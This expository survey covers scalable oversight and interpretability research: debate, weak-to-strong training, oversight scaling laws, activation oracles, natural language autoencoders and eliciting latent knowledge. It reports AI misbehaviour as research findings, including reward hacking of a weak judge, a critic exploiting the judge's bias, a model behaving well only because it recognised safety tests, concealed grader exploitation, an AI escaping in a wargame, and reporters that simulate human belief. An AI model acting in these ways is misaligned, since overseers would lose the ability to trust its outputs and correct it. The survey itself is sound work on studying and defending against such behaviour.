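Debate may be more useful for training a model than for settling a single question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Flash Lite itself could solve only 66.7% of the test problems. When it judged solutions without help, the stronger model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training with an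 answer key raised accuracy to 77.3%.

A judge can therefore help train a model that is better at the task than the judge. But the critic also learned to win by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. That might not be enough to explain a flaw in the answer to a difficult scientific question.

### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

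Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training accepts that some of them will be wrong and relies on the stronger model to learn the right lesson anyway. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in place of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the design:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its score is the weak performance.
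2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A PGR of zero means that the large model does no better than its supervisor.

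The method can work because a large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, so the labels mainly have to show which of its abilities people want. But the model can also learn to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a training term that strengthens the large model's confidence in its own predictions, which improved the results on most of their language tasks. With this change, a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 could bring GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on those tasks. The term could also entrench the large model's own errors.

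Later work found limits that matter for superhuman systems. In the image-recognition experiments in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the student's results depend on how accurate the supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Too much training on the weak labels also worsens the student's results, because the student starts to fit the labels' errors.

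Calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) requires correct answers, because the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on them. If people had correct answers for a superhuman system's work, they could train the system on them directly. Without those answers, an overseer would have to assume that results measured on questions with known answers also hold for questions without them.

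### How far apart can overseer and system be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings work as in chess:

probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

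Here G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once greater general capability no longer helps.

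From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, using whatever number of overseers worked best:

| Game | What the Guard must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberately hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
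| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a Guard who guesses would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

A chain of overseers divides the gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. The figures below are calculated with the formulas of Engels and colleagues for an invented case with a gap of 1,000 points, where each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The first column shows how much the task itself favours oversight, measured as the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability.

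| Guard's lead at equal ability | One overseer | Best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.3% | 0.3% (one step) |
| 400 points | 3% | 25% (five steps) |
| 800 points | 24% | 86% (six steps) |

A chain can help a lot if an overseer can already catch an equally capable system more easily than the system can deceive it. Otherwise, more steps only add chances to fail. Even at the 86% in the last row, about one chain in seven breaks, which would be far too many for a dangerous system.

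The estimates come from simple games between early 2025 models that researchers had told to act hostile. The calculation also treats each step as independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses may help the next model hide something. On the other hand, stronger models in the code game were no better at hiding their flaws, only more likely to write ones that worked.

### People with AI assistants

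A person can also judge with help from AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI together could do better than AI alone on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception.

GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly. Sending some questions to people, based on how confident the model and the people were, raised accuracy to 69.3%. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached 77.8%.

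The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But they improved mainly where the model had offered a correct answer. Where it was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help, the gain was small and could have been chance.

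In another version, the model split each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, but made no difference to detecting deception. The researchers suggest this was because the model had divided up the topics of the conversations, and none of the parts covered whether the AI was being deceptive.

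Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Critiques by AI models have also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the critics sometimes invent problems.

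Few of these methods seem to have been used outside research. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. However, Li and colleagues point to a method related to debate in large-scale training for mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

### What a person still has to grasp

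These methods reduce how much a person has to understand, either by removing the need to understand the work or by dividing it into pieces small enough to judge.

| Method | Effect on understanding | What a person must still grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | Replaces it | What the statement says |
| Weak-to-strong training | Replaces it | Enough examples to give mostly correct labels, and why the lesson should carry over to harder ones |
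| Chain of AI overseers | Replaces it after the first step | How the first overseer behaves, and why each later one deserves trust |
| Debate | Divides it | The last disputed point, and how the subclaims support the conclusion |
| Splitting a task into parts | Divides it | Each part she answers, and whether the parts cover what matters |

Among these substitutes for understanding the work, only formal checking offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how an AI system will behave. Weak-to-strong training and chains of overseers require people to understand something about the models instead.

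Debate keeps a person involved, but she may learn very little about the discovery. Two Go programs could debate move 37 by playing on from it, with one defending the move and the other trying to refute it. A judge who knew only how to count the score could then say who had won without knowing what the move was for. She would also be relying on the opponent to find the best replies, and copies of KataGo playing each other never found its weakness with rings of stones. Two copies of the same model could miss the same flaw in a scientific argument, so neither would point it out to the judge.

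## Can automated interpretability keep pace with larger models?

Looking inside a system can reveal problems that a debate would miss, but people do this slowly. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three simple circuits in small networks designed to be readable. Automated interpretability uses AI models to produce and test explanations of other models.

Hughes and colleagues hoped that automated interpretability would help people follow open-ended systems. With the methods of 2024, researchers would have needed a "formidable" effort for every field a system worked in. If AI did the explaining, the explanations might improve as the systems grew more complex. Hughes and colleagues called this a sizeable challenge, because the AI would have to be able to explain whatever the system came up with.

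### How good the explanations would have to be

In the earlier illustration, an observer who could retain only three artifacts stopped learning after the third. Suppose that explanations compress artifacts by a factor k, so that each takes up 1/k of the space in her memory and loses nothing she needs. She can then retain km artifacts instead of m, and her loss becomes:

ℓ(t, T) = T − min(t, km)

With m = 3 and k = 4, learnability fails at 12 artifacts instead of 3. The table shows her loss if she reviews each artifact as it arrives.

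| Artifact under review | Loss without explanations | Loss with k = 4 | k needed to keep the loss at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13th | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 100th | 97 | 88 | 33 |
| 1,000th | 997 | 988 | 333 |

A fixed k only postpones the failure. To keep up, k has to grow in proportion to the number of artifacts.

A good theory can cover more cases without giving people more to remember. Newton's laws are the same for a million planets as for ten. But this works only because all planets obey the same laws, and an AI system's inventions might have much less in common.

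The observer could also raise k by leaving out details. Hughes and colleagues offer an alternative definition of open-endedness based on compression, in which a system is learnable if seeing more artifacts lets the observer describe a later one more briefly. Her description can be inexact, up to a fixed error. Without that limit, she could describe every artifact as "a design", which would be very short but explain nothing.

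### Explaining one neuron at a time

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to automate the explanation of single neurons. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method:

1. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and picked the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 read them, together with the neuron's activity at each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.
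2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each word.
3. The researchers scored the description by how well the predicted activity correlated with the real activity. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

If the description were "words for family members", for example, GPT-4 would predict high activity at "mother" and low activity at "table".

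OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons weren't very interesting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote.

The results on model size were also discouraging. Scores fell sharply as the model under study grew, and descriptions improved only slowly as explainers became more capable. GPT-4, the explainer, probably had over 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, the model it explained, but a developer that wants to explain its largest model has no larger model to use.

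Part of the trouble was that many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Researchers have since looked for such combinations on a large scale with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time.

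Describing features has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that earlier methods would have cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, while its own would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on which model wrote the descriptions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. At EleutherAI's lowest price per feature, a billion descriptions would cost about $870,000, though larger models would cost more to run. A person who spent one second on each description would need 32 years without sleep to read them all, so someone still has to condense them.

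A high score also doesn't show that a description explains what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops, which might make the model capitalize the next word or might count sentences. The description "active at full stops" would score equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident.

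### Agents that plan experiments

A researcher who suspected that a neuron counted sentences would test the idea on new text. MAIA, an interpretability agent that Atkinson and Feucht also describe, runs this kind of test on networks that process images. It takes a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and returns a written answer. To find the answer, a language model designs experiments. It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images or edit existing ones, and use the results to choose the next experiment. If a neuron responded to photographs of dogs on grass, the agent could remove the grass to see whether the neuron still responded.

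MAIA's developers tested its explanation of a neuron by having another language model describe images that should or shouldn't activate the neuron, then generating those images and measuring the neuron's response. They also built artificial neurons whose function they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations of these neurons to an older method's, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people. This preference is encouraging, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and these tests don't show how MAIA would do on larger networks.

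### Models that read another model's activity

Researchers have since trained language models to read activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models that take in a target model's activations and a question in ordinary language, then answer in ordinary language.

The question contains placeholders, and the researchers add one of the target's activations at each:

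h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so that activations from different places have a similar strength.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target and is then trained on about a million examples. These include questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took ten hours on one high-end chip.

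An oracle could cheat by working out from the activations what text the target was reading, and then answering as any reader of that text would. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested it on information that wasn't in the text:

- **Secret words.** They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals.
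- **Secret instructions.** A model followed encoded instructions that it wouldn't reveal. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method.
- **Invented people.** They trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It answered about 14% of the questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

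These tests are hard, and the oracle never trained on activations from the altered models. But the open models gave the right facts more than 80% of the time when the researchers simply asked them. In one of the three secret-keeping tests, a prompt-wording trick also worked better than the oracle. The oracle often gave wrong answers without indicating any uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce these errors. They split passages of a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. This and other changes raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores zero. The answers became less vague and contained fewer made-up details, but the researchers still describe the gain in capability as marginal.

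Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to catch errors. On the secret-word test, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% were right. But that left answers for only 19.4% of the cases, so the filter also discarded about three fifths of the correct answers. An overseer could use it to confirm a suspicion, but could not conclude that nothing was wrong when it gave no answer.

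### Explaining without a question

An overseer who suspects nothing won't know what to ask an oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no question. One model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure like this:

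variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The Anthropic autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The autoencoder's text can lead researchers to a cause they can check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then searched for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

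They also used the autoencoder to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of the records showed such signs. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its text. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strong the suspicion was.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the autoencoder to an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that questions a model, inspects its internals and tests its own hypotheses. The agent had to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded it, and to hide that it was doing so. With the autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause even without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The choice of layer also mattered, because the output of autoencoders trained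 on a later layer never mentioned the grading system.

The text contains many false statements. The researchers could check those about the passage the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, which rated 64% of claims about a passage's theme as plausible, but only 28% of claims about particular names and 24% of claims about other details. Nobody can check claims about the model's thoughts as directly, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more accurate.

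Before the main training, the autoencoder learns to write from another model's guesses about what the target is thinking. In a more worrying experiment from the same analysis, the experimenters asked for deliberately false guesses. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may provide much of what the reconstruction needs. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual documents, and even its normal autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's. Still, it shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a true explanation.

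### What happens as the models grow

The activation-reading methods remove one obstacle that Bills and colleagues faced. The explainer starts as a copy of the model it explains, so it grows with that model, and nobody has to find an explainer 1,000 times larger. It is less clear whether its explanations stay equally good as the model grows.

| Method | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron descriptions | The explainer | Scores rose slowly |
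| Neuron descriptions | The model under study | Scores plummeted |
| Activation oracles | Both, across different models | About 14% on invented people for open models, 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Natural language autoencoders | Both, across three Claude models | The one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores but did best on four of five other tests |

The last two rows don't isolate the effect of size, because the oracle for Claude used a somewhat different training method and the Claude autoencoders had different training budgets.

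*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it varies only the explainer and keeps the target model fixed at 8 billion parameters. Increasing the explainer from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters improved most results. An 8-billion-parameter explainer did not consistently beat the 4-billion one, but a 14-billion one did best on most tasks. The explainer's size made little difference when sorting texts into broad categories, but much more when recovering specific facts. An overseer may therefore be able to tell what a model is thinking about well before she can rely on the details.

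These tools also become harder to use on longer passages. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or word-pieces) to explain the activation at a single token. Explaining a 10,000-token passage would therefore produce about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer passages impractical. For the overseer in the illustration, this is the opposite of compression, because she has 500 times as much to read as in the original passage. An AI agent can search and summarise the text for her, but then she also relies on the agent.

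### What an explanation in words can miss

OpenAI warned in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A description in ordinary language could then replace that concept with the nearest familiar idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model holds information it can't put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools could detect it in the model's activity.

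People can describe many new ideas by combining existing words, and could invent words for the rest. The reconstruction score also helps, because it roughly measures how much the text leaves out. With a score of 0.7, 30% of the variation in the activations is missing. But we can't tell from the score whether the missing part is a new concept, an unimportant detail or noise.

A short explanation may also be unfaithful because it leaves out something important. A vague description is hard to prove wrong, and one that fits a neuron's usual behaviour may fail on unusual text, where an overseer most needs it. A practical test is to change something and see whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the autoencoder's text indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along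 with related words, converted the difference into a change in the model's activity, and applied it. The model switched to "mouse" or a word that rhymed with it about half the time, so the explanation had captured some, but not all, of what influenced the model.

An overseer rarely needs a complete explanation. A correct warning that a model thinks it is taking a test is useful even if nobody knows how the model reached that conclusion. But she can't easily tell whether the explanation left out something more important.

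Finally, the overseer has to trust the explainer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that models of this kind often report their own knowledge instead of the target's, and that an explainer can pass some of the usual tests by reading the conversation alone. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Asking the explainer how sure it is may not help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that signs of uncertainty in a model's activity don't show up in its stated confidence, and that oracles have the same problem.

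One partial remedy is to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found are more likely to be true. They also tested whether their two models shared a secret code by rewording the explanations, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the models were probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the text.

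If the explainer is a different model from the target, the two are less likely to share a blind spot. But Karvonen and colleagues cite research in which models explained their own workings better than other models could. A developer may therefore have to choose between an explainer that explains the target well and one that is independent of it. A copy of the target keeps pace with it automatically, but if the target is untrustworthy, the copy might be too.

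### Full understanding or useful tools?

In 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He expected this within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

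On those dates, the AI would arrive at least three years before the scan. Amodei suggested speeding up interpretability research and using export controls on chips to give the United States a lead of a year or two, part of which it could spend on that research. Even the full lead wouldn't close the gap on its own. But he didn't regard the race as all or nothing, since each advance would help people find more problems. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

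In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks because they were disappointed by the progress, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity, and later concluded that this measure had taught them little about whether the tools were useful. They now preferred tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and recommended trying the simplest method first.

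Their main example came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared its activity on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition, then subtracted that direction from its activity. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This showed the researchers that the original result was misleading, even though nobody fully understood what was happening inside the model.

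Critics object that useful tasks are a poor guide to deep discoveries. One reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge work by such measures, whatever scores well survives, whether or not it produced understanding.

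Both objections have some force, but Nanda and colleagues didn't want everyone to stop pursuing full reverse-engineering. They called it "one bet among several" and said it should also have to prove itself on real tasks. Earlier that year, Nanda had told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he wanted a portfolio of methods. He was especially keen on probes, simple detectors that researchers train to recognise one thing in a model's activity.

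By mid-2026, the two sides had moved closer together. Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders to examine new models before release. These are practical tools for suggesting hypotheses, but they don't reveal the mechanism behind a model's behaviour, which Amodei's scan was meant to do. Nanda co-authored the paper by Bauer and colleagues, who expect autoencoders to become a better basis for training oracles and suggest that this kind of research may scale well as models become more capable. They also acknowledge that reading a model's written reasoning often gives the same insight, and they expect oracles to be most valuable where models reason without writing.

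Amodei's target for 2027 still looks distant because a tool that gets about a quarter of the details right can't reliably detect most problems. Nanda and colleagues' approach has produced more that overseers can use today, but it is also limited by what researchers can check. They can check whether a tool has found a hidden goal if someone put it there on purpose, but they would have no answer to check against if a superhuman system developed a goal or a concept of its own.

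## Can a model teach the people who oversee it?

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders do not tailor their explanations of a model to the person asking. A teacher would first find out what the overseer already understands. A language model might be able to do the same, because it can hold a conversation.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, call this approach agentic interpretability. Over many turns, the model learns what the user knows and uses that to help her understand how the model works. This can be as simple as remembering that she said she knew nothing about gravitational waves. The model should also take the initiative, for example by clearing up a misunderstanding she hasn't noticed. Kim and colleagues value the understanding she gains because it helps people keep up with more capable systems.

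They give hypothetical examples but no experiments. In one, a language-model version of AlphaZero finds that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, so it sets her puzzles that she can solve with help but not yet alone. In another, a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including its failures, points out patterns that the developers have missed.

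### What a cooperative teacher can miss

People need a model's cooperation to learn from it, but not to inspect it from outside. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may give up completeness in exchange for interaction, since a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is trying to mislead the user. They also accept that inspection is probably better for high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals. Part of their case for teaching is that most advanced models don't yet show severe, consistent deception, so people have a chance to learn from them before that changes.

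They also suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers could switch off or amplify parts of a network while asking the model to explain what had changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. This might expose some lies, but it would need to be tested before anyone could rely on it.

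Even a cooperative model may explain itself poorly. Native speakers produce grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules, and Kim and colleagues say that models similarly don't know why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the user's questions become part of the method, so two people may get different explanations of the same model. Kim and colleagues propose ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check. This would make the explanation easier to share and criticise, but it would still contain the model's errors.

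### New words for a model's concepts

A teacher also needs words for what she teaches, and a model may have concepts that people have never named. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should create new words for such concepts. Existing words could probably describe any concept at enough length, but ideas that build on it would then be hard to discuss, as houseboats would be if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. A new word also reminds researchers that a model's concept may only partly match the nearest human one.

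A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To teach it a new word, researchers do the following:

1. They add a word with its own embedding, which starts as a copy of some unrelated word's.
2. They write requests that include the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each one with a response that shows the concept and another that doesn't.
3. They train only the new embedding, so that the word makes the first kind of response more likely.

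The rest of the model stays frozen. If nobody uses the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with seven simple concepts. They measured how far each word moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with word − ordinary score) / (score of examples − ordinary score)

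For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, so Gemma's answers with it averaged about two sentences.

The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant. It had never seen a definition, but it described the word for wrong answers as producing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, they replaced the word in the request with its description and measured the effect.

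| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, but a stronger model wrote them by summarising Gemma's replies to a dozen questions. The result therefore shows what the two models could do together.

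The synonyms are a bigger problem for a human student. One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack", which makes little sense to a person. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, cutting the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. For the wrong-answer word, Gemma gave "small" and "tiny". Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. A description can therefore pass the test by having the right effect on a model and still mislead a human reader.

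People can control a model by typing the new words into a request alongside ordinary language. But they can do this without understanding the words, and these seven concepts came from people, so there was nothing new to learn from them.

Two other experiments came closer to teaching a machine concept. In the earlier paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers written in response to requests for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when the requests were for "extremely not" good ones. In their example, the good answer was effusive and the bad one was a refusal, so a reader can learn something from it about how Gemma scores answers.

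In the later paper, a word stood for answers that a stronger model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when the request included the word, compared with 28% when it included five examples instead. People don't already know what such answers look like. The word let them ask for one, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone learned to recognise one. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), a follow-up, is also about controlling models.

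### What the model knows and what a person would believe

A shared vocabulary lets an overseer ask better questions, but she also needs honest answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why ordinary training might not produce them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense have information about the tampering, though the video gives no sign of it.

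The obvious solution is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones. But training could produce either a direct translator, which puts the system's internal information into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

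| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | "It's there" | "It's there" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | "It's gone" | "It's there" | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, and the training data can't include it because people would label it wrongly. If a few such cases get in with the wrong label, training favors the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake and scores higher.

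Christiano and colleagues consider improving the training data by having a person who planned the tampering label the video, since she would know what had happened. But the reporter could then learn to simulate a person who checks for every trick that people know, and it would still miss tricks that no person could think of.

They also consider having AI assistants teach people more about the world, and they generously assume that the assistants are honest and do their best. They object that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the process of small, repeated adjustments by which a neural network learns, only has to improve the network's predictions, whereas people have to understand each step of what they learn. A system that could explain why a protein folds as it does might therefore cost much more to train than one that only predicted its shape. With a limited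 budget, the predictor could get ahead of even the best-taught person, and a reporter that simulated that person would miss whatever she hadn't learned.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they needed to show only that this was plausible, and they didn't show that it was likely.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. For a question about some fact Y, the two kinds of answer are:

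honest answer: the value of Y that is most probable given the system's beliefs and what it observes

simulated answer: the value of Y that is most probable given the evaluator's beliefs and what the evaluator observes

Suppose people train a system to say whether code is correct, and every label they give it is right. The system could have learned to recognise correct code, or to simulate the engineer who labels it by predicting what they would say. Its answers would differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training data, feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest system. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, the most capable systems will all be simulators.

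The first result shows that training may produce a simulator, but it does not establish how often this will happen. It covers training methods that do not favour any one of several equally capable systems, so developers could try to favour honest systems in some other way, such as by using interpretability tools to give feedback on what happens inside the model. The theorem also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it does not address the problem of unnamed concepts.

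The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how developers could also reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. In two imagined worlds, the camera shows the same picture, but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the reward might rule out the simplest simulators. But a reporter can respond to a difference between two worlds and still describe it wrongly.

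Some evidence from real models is encouraging. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained models without human labels and matched or exceeded human supervision on several tasks. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed from many of their responses. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive value of the inferred belief, so these models report their beliefs fairly consistently. But a human simulator, a model that always answers as a person would, might look just as consistent.

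*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgements from good and bad evaluators, then asks it to respond as if to an ideal one. This could help if the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator people can provide, but that extrapolation is the hardest part to check.

### When training rewards a convincing answer

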